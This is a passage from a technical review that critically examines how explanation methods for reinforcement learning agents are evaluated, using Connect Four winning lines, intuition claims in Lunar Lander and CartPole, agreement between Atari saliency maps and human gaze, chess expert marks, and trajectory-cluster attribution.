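| The row, for an agent in the bottom row of the gridworld | 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| The sign's direction, at the junction | 0.25 | 0 | -0.25 |
| The clue, after the first Mastermind guess | Positive | Positive | Negative |

The sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the length of the journey. Its prediction score is negative because the car sees a right-pointing sign only when it is far from its destination, so seeing one lowers the predicted return. The Mastermind clue improves the agent's return by helping it choose its next guess. But the clue lowers the predicted return, because a different clue would have left only one possible code.

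A person who thinks the sign matters will agree with the behaviour score, and a person who thinks it makes no difference will agree with the outcome score. Each is right about what that score measures. Before researchers compare an explanation with someone's intuition, they need to know that the person is judging the same thing the calculation measures. The question "Which features are important?" is too vague to ensure this.

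### Which pieces win at Connect Four?

In the comparisons so far, researchers discussed a few states one at a time. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) counted matches over hundreds of positions in Connect Four, a game in which players drop coloured pieces into columns and win by getting four in a line.

They first dealt with the problem of removing a feature. During training, they hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces, up to half of them at a time, while still showing the agent which squares were occupied. The agent therefore learned to play from incomplete boards, and a hidden colour was a normal input for it. This training also made the agent weaker. It won 66% of the time against a search program limited to 1,000 simulated games, compared with 94% for an agent trained with every colour visible.

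They let the agent play against itself and collected 500 boards on which it was about to win and its confidence in the winning move was at least 90%. They treated the pieces that formed a line of four with that move as the correct answer. There are normally three such pieces, but there are more when the move completes several lines. For each explanation method, they counted how many of the three highest-scoring pieces were correct.

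Shapley values estimated by random sampling identified at least two correct pieces on at least 75% of the boards. Three random picks would do so less than 5% of the time on a board with 20 pieces and one winning line.

The methods also competed in a tournament. Each method selected half of the colours to reveal, the agent moved using only those, and each pair of methods played 1,000 games. A method should do well if it reveals the colours the agent needs.

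| Method | How it scores pieces | Winning-line test | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | Approximates Shapley values with a backward pass through the network | Much better than sampled Shapley values | Top group |
| GuidedBackprop | Computes a gradient with modified rules | Much better than sampled Shapley values | Top group |
| Gradient | Takes the plain derivative | Much better than sampled Shapley values | Middle group |
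| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the output score among neurons, layer by layer | Much better than sampled Shapley values | Middle group |
| Sampled Shapley values | Averages over random sets of visible colours | At least two pieces on at least 75% of boards | Not entered |
| Frank–Wolfe search | Looks for a small set of colours that preserves the move's probability | Generally worse than sampled Shapley values | Top group |

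A method called DeepTaylor also finished in the tournament's middle group, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the board, did worst.

Approximations that take less computation beat sampled Shapley values, even though Shapley values have stronger theoretical guarantees. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the agent's behaviour on boards with few visible colours explains this. When they hid more than half the colours, the sampled values got worse, even for an agent that had trained with any number of colours hidden. That agent's moves were close to random on many of these boards, because a nearly unmarked board often has no clearly best move. The Shapley formula also averages over these boards, and its guarantees do not make the agent's behaviour on them informative.

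### Does the agent look at the winning line?

The winning line is certainly task ground truth, because under the rules of Connect Four those three pieces make the move a win. The rules don't show whether the line is also model ground truth. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that since the agent finds a winning move in 99% of cases, it "stands to reason" that the agent uses the pieces in the line.

This is plausible, but the agent's success does not prove it. A winning move may also block the opponent, so the agent might choose it for that reason. Or the agent might respond to two pieces of the line and some other pattern that usually appears with the third. Selecting boards where the agent is confident makes it more likely that the agent has recognised something, but does not show what it has recognised.

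The Frank–Wolfe results give some reason for doubt. This method searches directly for colours that preserve the agent's choice. It did as well as any other method in the tournament, yet it often missed the winning line. Wäldchen and colleagues report that the pieces it selected often suggested the right move for a different reason, so the agent can sometimes find the winning move without being shown the whole line. But the low score may have other causes. The search uses partly visible colours, which the agent never saw in training. It also often gives several pieces the maximum score, and Wäldchen and colleagues broke these ties at random.

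They point out that tests with human judges cannot show whether an unintuitive explanation comes from the network's reasoning or from the explanation method. Their winning-line test has the same weakness, because if a method picks a piece outside the line, either the method is wrong or the agent uses that piece. The test is still better than an author's impression, because every board has a fixed answer and anyone can count the misses.

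### "Agrees with intuition" in Lunar Lander and CartPole

Many papers compare explanations with intuition informally, by showing an explanation, calling it sensible and giving a reason. A reader can better judge such a claim by asking what result would have counted as disagreement.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built the explanation into the agent, so theirs is not strictly a post-hoc method. A designer supplies features that people understand, such as velocity, tilt and a safe landing. One part of the network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate after an action, and a second part combines these predictions, $F_i(s,a)$, into a Q-value. The explanation of why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$ then divides the gap between their Q-values:

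$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i \,\big[F_i(s,a) - F_i(s,b)\big]$$

The method computes the weights $\theta_i$ by averaging the gradient of the second part along a straight line between the two sets of predictions. It then selects the smallest set of positive terms that outweighs all the negative ones, to keep the explanation short. For example, if the terms are +5, +2 and -3, the explanation needs only the +5 to outweigh the -3.

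In the Lunar Lander example, the craft is falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent slightly prefers the main engine to the right engine, and strongly prefers it to the left engine or to doing nothing. When the main engine is compared with doing nothing, the largest term is velocity, which makes sense because the craft needs to slow down. If fuel use had been the largest term, the explanation would have clearly disagreed with intuition.

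The comparison with the left engine is less clear. The main terms were velocity and landing, although tilt was an available feature and the obvious objection to firing the left engine is that it would speed up the rotation. Lin and colleagues say that this result agrees with common sense, because faster rotation would force more extreme corrections later and put the landing at risk. That may be true, but the agreement would have seemed even more obvious if tilt had come first, so at least two different results would have counted as agreeing with intuition. For the near-tie with the right engine, they call the reason "more arbitrary" but still in agreement with intuition.

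Their CartPole example is stronger because the task is symmetrical. The cart is near the right edge of the track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushes left, and the explanation mainly credits the cart's position, as anyone would expect. They then reverse the sign of every number in the state, which puts the cart near the left edge and moving left. A good agent should now push right, but the agent still pushes left, and the explanation credits the pole's angle instead.

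Disagreement did occur here. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had seldom been there. The agent does have a flaw, since its action is wrong whatever the explanation. But the proposed cause is a guess, which they could test by training the agent more near the left edge and checking whether its preference changes.

Lin and colleagues took the sensible explanation as a reason to trust the agent and the strange one as evidence that the agent was faulty, and they never blamed the explanation itself. This is partly justified, because the agent computes its Q-values from the same predictions that appear in the explanation, and the terms add up to the gap. With a post-hoc method, a strange explanation could equally be the method's fault. Even in Lin and colleagues' agent, the predictions may be poor in states it has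 rarely visited.

### Which feature should come first in CartPole?

In *Nested Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Laudanski and colleagues (2021) trained one system on two versions of CartPole, the ordinary one and one where a constant force of 5 newtons pushes the cart left. The system's Q-function has a part that both versions share and an extra part for the version with the force.

Mandyam and colleagues applied the SHAP package to the function's five inputs: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and velocity, and the action. In both versions, cart position ranked first and action last. They list this among several patterns that "agree with prior intuition" and say the constant force is the likely reason for the emphasis on position.

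They do not describe an intuition that would have predicted this ranking. Many people would probably have put the pole's angle first, since the aim is to stop the pole from falling, and a ranking with the angle first would have been at least as easy to call intuitive. The reason they give directly fits only the version with a constant force, but position also ranked first in the ordinary version. They say that the policy adapts to the importance of position in both versions. The shared part of the Q-function makes this possible, but they do not show that it happens.

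The action's low rank needs more explanation than it gets. An agent of this kind chooses by comparing the Q-values of its actions, so only the action input can make it prefer left to right in a given state. That input can still score low because Q-values may vary a lot between safe and dangerous states but only a little between two actions in the same state. The ranking therefore describes what the function's predictions depend on, which is different from what decides the agent's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues exposed the same confusion between the two with the north-only gridworld.

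One of the patterns matched a more specific prediction that could have failed. Position scored much higher in the version with the force, as it should if the policy is compensating for the push. Mandyam and colleagues could have tested this further, since they had already compared performance under forces from 0 to 10 newtons. If the force explains position's high score, the score should rise as the force increases, and position should lose some of its lead when the force is zero.

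### Good policies can use different features

Even when we know the complete solution to a task, we may not know which features an agent uses. At the junction with two equally short routes, one car might follow the sign, another might always turn left, and a third might choose at random. All three are optimal, but only the first uses the sign. In the two-letter version of Mastermind, every first guess is equally good, so an optimal agent may choose AA even though the game doesn't require it. Someone who scores explanations by the features an optimal agent "should" use will mark down a correct explanation of an agent that chooses between equally good actions in some other way.

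Correlated features cause trouble in small environments too, as with the corridor agent's Shapley values. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own policy can create the correlation. In the gridworld with the "east" cell, the column, x, determines the action only because the optimal agent never enters a certain other cell in that column. Another agent might act identically in the "east" cell but sometimes enter the other cell and go north there. If the explanation method fills in missing features from visited states, x would then no longer determine the action, and its score in the "east" cell could change even though the action there is the same.

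### From small worlds to large ones

According to Beechey and colleagues, the Minesweeper game, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, is already close to the limit of exact calculation. Most agents that people want to explain are far beyond that limit.

A failure in a small environment can still matter for large ones, because it can refute a general claim about a method. The north-only gridworld refutes the claim that Shapley values of a Q-function always measure a feature's contribution to performance. Success in a small environment is weaker evidence about large ones, because a method may work only when features are few, actions are simple and removed features are easy to replace.

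Miró-Nicolau and colleagues show that the same explanation method can score very differently in different settings, though they tested classifiers rather than agents. They measured how much explanations overlapped with a ground truth obtained by intervening on the inputs, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 0.98 on a network with three numerical inputs. On silhouettes of artificial birds, they scored 0.38, and on a second measure they were level with a random map.

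Part of this drop comes from how the true importance of a feature was defined. For the three numerical inputs, true importance was how much lowering the feature by one of 100 small steps changed the network's output. A gradient is the rate of change for a very small step, so it was almost bound to match, and the high score came partly from using nearly the same calculation for the explanation and the answer. For the birds, true importance was the effect of removing a whole part, such as the beak or the wings, and a gradient gives little information about a change that large.

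## Do attributions fall where people look and on what experts mark?

Atari games have too many states for anyone to work out the best action in each one, so researchers have no correct answer to check a saliency map against. Some instead compare the map with players' gaze or experts' marks.

### How gaze becomes a map

Most comparisons of attributions with human gaze in Atari games rely on one dataset, *Atari-HEAD*, for which Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of four amateur players across 20 games. It contains 117 hours of play, with about 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The eye tracker was off by 0.4 degrees of visual angle on average, less than 1% of the size of the screen.

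Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people take at least a quarter of a second to react. A player therefore presses the key about 15 frames after seeing the reason to press it, and the recording pairs the key press with the wrong frame. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran the game continuously at 20 frames per second. The pauses also gave players time to look at everything they wanted to, and in eight games they scored close to or above the world record. The human gaze used for comparison therefore comes from four people playing unusually well and at a slow pace.

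A gaze recording is a list of points, whereas a saliency map has a value for every pixel. Researchers therefore blur each point into a bell-shaped spot, usually with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, which roughly represents the area the eye sees sharply. They then scale the values to add up to 1 across the screen. Scaling the saliency map in the same way lets them compare the two maps pixel by pixel.

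### Two measures of agreement

Let $Q_i$ be the share of gaze in cell $i$ and $P_i$ the share of saliency, with means $\bar Q$ and $\bar P$. The correlation coefficient (CC) is 1 if the two maps rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated:

$$CC = \frac{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)(Q_i - \bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2 \; \sum_i (Q_i - \bar Q)^2}}$$

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which SARFA uses to compare actions. Applied to the two maps, it is

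$$D_{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Suppose the screen has four cells, with gaze (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and saliency (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Both means are 0.25, so

$$CC = \frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.17}} \approx 0.73, \qquad D_{KL} = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.10$$

The last two cells add nothing to the divergence because the two shares within each cell are equal. The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

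CC penalises saliency where nobody looked and gaze where there is no saliency in the same way. The KL divergence weights each cell by its gaze, so it mainly penalises a saliency map for missing what the player looked at. If the saliency were 0.01 in the first cell and 0.79 in the second, the divergence would rise from 0.10 to 2.18. But if half of a map's saliency were distributed exactly like the gaze and the other half fell where nobody looked, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69. This smaller penalty is useful if we think the agent may properly depend on more than the player looks at.

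Neither number means much without a baseline. Suppose the first cell is the centre of the screen, and someone draws a map that always puts 0.7 there and 0.1 in each other cell. Against the same gaze, this map has a CC of 0.98 and a divergence of 0.05, so it matches gaze better than the agent's map on both measures without using any information about the agent. Real players do tend to look near the middle, as *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) found over a whole episode of the submarine game Seaquest. DeepGaze IIE, a network that predicts where people look in images, has a built-in bias towards the centre (*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, 2026). An agent's map therefore has to match gaze better than a centre map does before its agreement with gaze is evidence about the agent.

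Another option is to build the baseline into the measure. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) uses shuffled AUC, which is the probability that saliency is higher at a point where the player looked in this frame than at a point where players looked in other frames. A map that always marks the centre scores about 0.5, which is chance, because both sets of points cluster there.

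This correction can make a large difference. On a simpler measure, the average saliency at the points where players looked, one of their agents scored 1.59 standard deviations above the map's mean in the driving game Enduro, and the next best agent scored 0.92. But the top agent's shuffled AUC was only 0.53. The two results probably differ because Enduro players tend to look towards the middle of the screen, as heat maps in Krauss and Yairi (2025), *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, show.

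### Does saliency move towards human gaze during training?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained 540 agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to play Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. Guo and colleagues made saliency maps for the policy with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and compared maps on 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play.

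No person had played those frames, so they trained a second network to predict where a person would look. On recordings held out of training, its predictions had a CC of 0.56 with the actual gaze. Even saliency that exactly matched the players' real gaze would therefore probably score well below 1 in this comparison.

The average CC between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it, and the KL divergence also improved. In Freeway, for example, saliency gradually concentrated on the chicken that the player steers across a road.

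The figure for untrained agents is surprisingly high, since their weights are random. This is presumably because blurring a bright object disturbs almost any network more than blurring plain background, and people look at objects. The rise to 0.320 is therefore better evidence than the 0.320 itself. Guo and colleagues used the same frames throughout, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that with a fixed set of frames, changes in the maps can be attributed to changes in the network's weights.

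The study used two control maps, one based on motion between frames and the other on colours, brightness and edges that stand out. The trained agents' maps were more similar to human gaze than to either control. The study didn't include a centre map or a map of the average gaze in each game, so some of the agreement may come from important objects often being in the same part of the screen, and some of the rise in agreement may come from agents learning where that part is.

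They also found that five agents trained from different random seeds had very similar maps, with an average CC of 0.924. These maps matched each other far more closely than they matched human gaze. The agents may all have come to depend on the same features, or the blurring method may produce similar maps for different networks, but the comparison with gaze can't show which.

### Do better players have more human maps?

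Within each game, agents' scores during training correlated strongly with how closely their maps matched human gaze. The correlation averaged 0.81 when the match was measured by CC and 0.79 when it was measured by KL divergence. Guo and colleagues concluded that small changes in similarity to human gaze reliably predict changes in performance.

That conclusion is too strong, because the score and the similarity to gaze both tend to rise during training, which is enough to make them correlate. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score correlated at 0.91 with similarity to gaze, but also at 0.82 with similarity to the motion map. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became more like human gaze even though the agents never scored a point. The averages leave this game out because a correlation with a constant score is undefined.

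Comparing finished agents avoids the problem of training time. Guo and colleagues took agents that others had trained with six further algorithms and again found that higher scorers had maps more like people's. The correlation averaged 0.63 over five games, from 0.30 in Frostbite to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. They first cropped the score display out of the maps, because agents that estimate values tend to have saliency there. Cropping makes the algorithms easier to compare, but it removes a clear difference between some of the agents and people.

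Nikulin and colleagues found no such pattern. Their saliency maps came from an extra layer in the network that weights parts of the image, not from a post-hoc method. They compared five network designs with recorded gaze in five games, and none was clearly best. They report that all the designs did better than random, but three of their 25 shuffled AUC scores are below 0.5, the chance level, with the lowest being 0.42 in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, the design that scored the most points (2,440 on average) had the lowest agreement with gaze, at 0.45, and the design with the highest agreement, at 0.69, scored 1,368.

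Agreement with human gaze can also change without any change in performance. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes models trained on human gaze that answer questions about images. When the researchers shuffled the gaze recordings so that they were paired with the wrong images, the models' agreement with human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but their accuracy stayed at about 56%. These models are not game-playing agents, but the result is a reason not to infer agreement from performance or performance from agreement.

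### Can gaze explain an agent's mistakes?

Guo and colleagues also collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, except in Freeway, where the agents were nearly perfect. They reasoned that if saliency matched human gaze less closely than usual in these frames, the agent had probably missed something important, while a closer match than usual meant it had probably detected the right objects but chosen the wrong action.

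Agreement between the agent's attention and human gaze fell in Montezuma's Revenge and rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, for example, both the attention map and the gaze map mark Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, but the agent still runs into the ghost. Krauss and Yairi say the study shows that agents fail more often when their attention diverges from human gaze, but this does not fit the results for Ms. Pac-Man or Seaquest.

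Agreement could have risen simply because everything important in these frames is in one place. Just before Pac-Man dies, a ghost is nearly always right beside him, so a map that responds to either will mark the same small area that a person looks at.

Guo and colleagues suspected something similar when they tested agents on late-game frames that only the human players had reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these frames contained new objects, such as a polar bear. It rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the frames contained no new objects. They suggested that these frames might show more dangerous moments, but said that only controlled experiments could confirm this.

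The diagnosis also assumes that the saliency map is faithful. If the policy responded to the ghost but the map didn't show it, a bad decision would look like a failure to detect the ghost. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for proving them, and recommend testing the hypotheses by changing the game.

### When the agent cares about different things

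Guo and colleagues also trained agents with discount factors γ from 0.1, which makes later rewards count for very little, to 0.9999. Saliency was most like human gaze at about 0.9, although the best value varied between games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, saliency was mainly on the ball at 0.9. At 0.9999 it was on the number of lives left, and at the usual setting of 0.99 it was on both.

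The blurring method was the same for both agents, but they were trained to value reward over different time horizons. The number of lives matters mainly in the long run, so it makes sense that an agent with γ at 0.9999 would depend on it more. The second agent's low agreement with gaze is therefore probably due to the agent, though someone who treated gaze as the right answer would conclude that the method works well on the first agent and badly on the second. A method that moved the saliency back to the ball would match gaze more closely but explain the agent less accurately.

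Agents with more human-like maps didn't always play better either. Agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 beat those with the usual 0.99 by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pac-Man, but 0.99 did best in most of the games.

People may also depend on long-term information without looking at it much. In Seaquest, saliency maps for agents with a high discount factor highlighted the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. A human player can glance at the bar and remember roughly how much oxygen is left, so the gaze map would show nothing there in most frames, even though the player is still using the information.

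### What gaze leaves out

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which shows in eye movements, from covert attention to something in memory or at the edge of vision. Guo and colleagues therefore treat gaze as a sufficient but not a necessary sign that a feature is important, which is why they preferred the more lenient KL divergence for some comparisons. Gaze may not be sufficient either, because a flashing object can draw the eye without affecting the player's decision. But a player who checks a distant enemy and decides to ignore it has, in a sense, used its position.

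Krauss and Yairi tried to find out which parts of the frame players depend on, without using gaze data. They trained one network to predict a player's next action from a partly hidden frame, and another to choose which few regions to leave visible. They did this separately for the Atari-HEAD players and for trained agents, in six games. The regions the second network learned to leave visible are an estimate of what each kind of player depends on.

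They then kept the regions where people had looked over the previous three seconds instead, giving more weight to recent gaze. With 16% of the frame's features visible, these gaze masks predicted the players' actions significantly worse than the learned masks did. Krauss and Yairi admit that this was to be expected, because they had trained the learned masks for this task. The differences between the masks are more informative. In Enduro, players look up the road at distant traffic, but the learned mask also keeps the player's own car, which players can presumably see out of the corner of their eye or remember. In a further test, new agents shown only the regions predicted to attract gaze learned poorly in all six games, which also suggests that gaze leaves out information needed to play.

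The learned masks for human players overlapped with gaze 3.26 times as much as random masks would, and the agents' masks 2.49 times as much. The agents' actions also seemed to depend on more of the screen, since hiding features reduced the accuracy of the predictions about twice as much for agents as for people. Krauss and Yairi stress that nobody has a true record of what players use, so these masks are estimates too. But if they are roughly right, a faithful map of an agent should agree with human gaze less than a faithful map of a person would, and a method that closed this gap would make the agent look more human than it is.

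Averaging over many frames can also hide differences. Lorenz and colleagues built an agent that divides the screen into 25 patches, looks at one in each step, and remembers only the last four. Unlike the saliency maps above, a record of its gaze shows for certain what visual information it had. Early in the game, it looked at similar places to people overall, but in a quite different sequence. In one scene from the game Asterix, its character was in the top left corner while it looked at an empty area in the middle right. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can mask fundamentally different ways of looking, so they are not enough to evaluate such an agent.

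### Which chess pieces matter?

Experts can mark something as important even if they barely looked at it, so their marks avoid some of these problems. Puri and colleagues compared their three experts' marks on the 100 chess puzzles with scores from SARFA and two older methods.

Puri and colleagues used ordinary AUC, the probability that a method scores a piece the experts marked higher than one they didn't. SARFA reached 0.92, higher than the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues, and higher than either of its own two components alone. It still scored 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unmarked piece from each puzzle.

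The experts' marks cannot show how Stockfish chose its moves, and SARFA's scores may not show much about that either. Stockfish searches possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. When someone removes a knight, the new values mostly reflect what the knight was doing on the board. Another strong program would probably produce similar values, and so a similar map, even if it worked differently inside. Both the experts' marks and SARFA's scores then largely reflect the position, which would explain why they agree so well.

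The choice of puzzles also makes agreement more likely, because the experts were explaining a move that a strong program would usually find. A harder test would use positions where the program plays a bad move or one that baffles experts, because a faithful map should sometimes differ from what the experts mark there.

Like blurring, SARFA can't assign importance to empty space, and the experts marked only pieces. The score of 0.92 therefore doesn't cover empty squares or open columns, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge can be essential to a move.

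### Do the maps help people solve puzzles?

In a separate study, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
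| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players, but the results for the other methods need caution. Puri and colleagues write that the maps of Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than no map, but in their own figures, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. A mix-up between the two older methods would not explain the contradiction, because players did worse with either of them than with no map.

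Even if the figures are right, they measure how well the maps work as hints. Stockfish had already chosen a move, and SARFA's map marked the pieces that made that move work. A map that also marks a queen that plays no part in the tactic may accurately reflect Stockfish's evaluation but still distract someone looking for the winning move.

Nobody asked the players anything about Stockfish. If a weaker program had chosen the wrong move, a faithful map of its decision would probably have led the players away from the solution, and the study would have rated the map lower as a result.

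## Can people recognise the training experience behind a decision?

People might find an explanation that attributes a decision to training trajectories easier to judge than a heat map, because a recorded run shows what an agent did and what happened as a result.

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents an attribution method designed for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. This makes it easy to retrain the agent without some of the recordings. Doing so is harder when an agent gathers its own experience, because deleting an early run would also change what the agent did and recorded afterwards.

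### From a decision to a cluster of trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues wanted to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would change the agent's action in a given state. Trying every set is impossible even for a small dataset. Sixty trajectories have 2⁶⁰ subsets, more than a billion billion, and each would need its own training run. Their method therefore groups the trajectories first. It has five steps:

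1. Encode each trajectory. A neural network for sequences turns every observation, action and reward into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the trajectory's embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings, so that similar trajectories end up together. The clustering algorithm, X-means, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Embed the dataset as a whole, and again with each cluster left out.
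4. Retrain the agent once without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, the initial weights and all the settings the same.
5. Compare the retrained agents' actions with the original action, and attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several clusters tie, choose the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

For the third step, let $t_i$ be the embedding of trajectory $i$, $M$ a constant and $T$ a temperature, which controls how evenly the result spreads out. The embedding $\bar d$ of a dataset has components

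$$\bar d_k = \frac{e^{\bar s_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{\bar s_l/T}}, \qquad \bar s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i$$

Let $\pi_j$ be the policy trained without cluster $j$, and $\bar d^{(j)}$ the embedding of the data it learned from. The fifth step is then

$$K = \arg\max_j \; d\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c = \arg\min_{j \in K} \; W\big(\bar d, \bar d^{(j)}\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between actions and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

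The corridor agent shows a weakness in removing one cluster at a time. Suppose it learned from three clusters of recordings. In cluster A, the goal is on the right and the recorded agent walks to it. In cluster B, the goal is also on the right, but the recorded agent walks left into the lava. In cluster C, the goal is on the left. Suppose the agent assigns a value of zero to any action it has never seen.

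When the goal is on the right, the agent steps right. It still does so if cluster A is removed from the training data, because it has learned from B that going left ends badly, and if only B is removed, because it has learned from A that going right ends well. Removing either one alone therefore doesn't change the action, as in the earlier example with features, where switching off one of two redundant signals had no effect. Removing C doesn't change the action either, so all three clusters score zero, and the method names the one whose removal changes the dataset least. That could be C, even though C contains nothing about what to do when the goal is on the right.

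### Can a distant run affect a decision?

Deshmukh and colleagues' main example is a seven-by-seven gridworld with walls, lava and more than one goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into the lava, and −0.1 for every other step. They recorded 60 trajectories from other agents, and the method sorted these into ten clusters. Some clusters had an obvious theme, such as falling into the lava or reaching the goal in the top right corner.

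In cell (1,1), the trained agent goes right. The method attributes this decision to a cluster of trajectories. Of the three shown from that cluster, one passes through (1,1) and the other two are some distance away. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experiences can significantly influence an agent's decisions.

Training runs that never visited the agent's current cell can still affect its decision there. Ignoring discounting, suppose that one goal is three steps to the right of the agent and another is six steps away in a different direction. The nearer goal is worth 1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8 and the farther one 0.5, so the agent goes right. If every run that reaches the nearer goal comes from the other side of the board, the agent has learned about that goal from runs that never visited its current cell. Deleting those runs could make it turn towards the other goal.

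But the example does not show that this happened at (1,1). The method removes a whole cluster of trajectories at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The trajectory through (1,1) might have changed the action by itself, and the two distant ones might be in the cluster only because the encoder gave them similar embeddings. Removing only the two distant trajectories and retraining would test this directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered the original evidence for distant influence weak, but they reproduced the effect, and their additional experiments with a formal measure supported it further.

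### How often the tie-break matters

Deshmukh and colleagues report how often each removal changed the gridworld agent's action and how often the method attributed a decision to each cluster. Their fractions for changed actions are all close to multiples of 1/49, so they convert easily into numbers of cells. The table lists the clusters in the order used to break ties.

| Cluster removed | Change in the dataset (largest = 1) | Cells where the action changes, out of 49 | Share of decisions attributed to it |
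|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0005 | 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0042 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.0058 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0111 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0.0163 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1745 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.0000 | 2 | 0 |

The agent has only four actions, so if the distance between actions only records whether they differ, all clusters that change the action tie, and the tie-break decides between them. Cluster 9 changes as many cells as any other cluster, but the method never attributed a decision to it. If the paper numbers its clusters consistently, cluster 9 contains the runs that fall into the lava, which a person would probably expect to matter.

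The changes in the third column add up to 40. There are 49 cells, so in at least nine of them no single removal changed the action. Some of those cells may be walls or goals, where the action means nothing. In any others, the method as written would still select a cluster, always cluster 6. The table doesn't show how much of cluster 6's 50% comes from such cells. All the shares are multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on as few as eight decisions.

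The Atari results raise a different problem, because retraining this kind of agent on slightly different data probably changes most of its actions anyway. In Seaquest, Deshmukh and colleagues found eight clusters, and the retrained agent chose a different action from the original about 90% to 94% of the time whichever cluster they removed. Two agents picking at random from the game's 18 actions would disagree 94% of the time. It seems unlikely that all eight clusters were essential to nearly every decision. Removing random sets of recordings of the same size would show how much change to expect from retraining alone.

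They also trained a Seaquest agent with a second algorithm and found that the method gave the clusters similar importance, which they took as a sign that it was reliable. Clusters 5 and 7 received the most attributions, with 31% and 26% under the first algorithm and 32% and 24% under the second. But removing either of these clusters changes the dataset less than removing any other, and the tie-break uses only the data, so it favours them whichever algorithm is used. The paper also reports identical figures, to four decimal places, for how often the action changed under each algorithm, which looks like a copying error.

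### Ten people and four trajectories

To compare the attributions with human judgement, Deshmukh and colleagues recruited ten people who fully understood the gridworld. Participants saw a cell, the agent's action there and several trajectories: two from the method's explanation, one random and one from a different cluster. In the first task, they chose the trajectory that best explained the action, and in the second, every trajectory that seemed relevant.

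In the first task, people chose one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time, averaged over what the paper calls three studies. In the second task, an average of nine of the ten people chose one particular trajectory from the method's explanation, but people often considered the explanation's other trajectory no better than a random one.

The participants knew the rules of the gridworld, but the question was about how the agent learned. To answer it properly, they would have had to work out what an offline learning algorithm would do with 60 recorded runs, and then what it would do with some of those runs missing. Most people would probably use a simpler rule and look for a run in which the agent passes through the cell and takes the same action there.

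That rule may well have led participants to the method's trajectories. The fifth step selects a cluster rather than individual trajectories, so Deshmukh and colleagues picked the three trajectories in it that best matched the state and action they were explaining. The random trajectory was not chosen for its match. Participants could therefore have recognised the similarity without knowing anything about the trajectories' effect on training. Similarity might also explain the split in the second task, if the popular trajectory passed through the cell and the other one did not.

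A fairer comparison would choose the alternatives in the same way, by taking the closest matches from clusters the method did not select. If people still preferred the method's trajectories, resemblance to the current state would no longer easily explain their preference.

### What result would have counted against the method?

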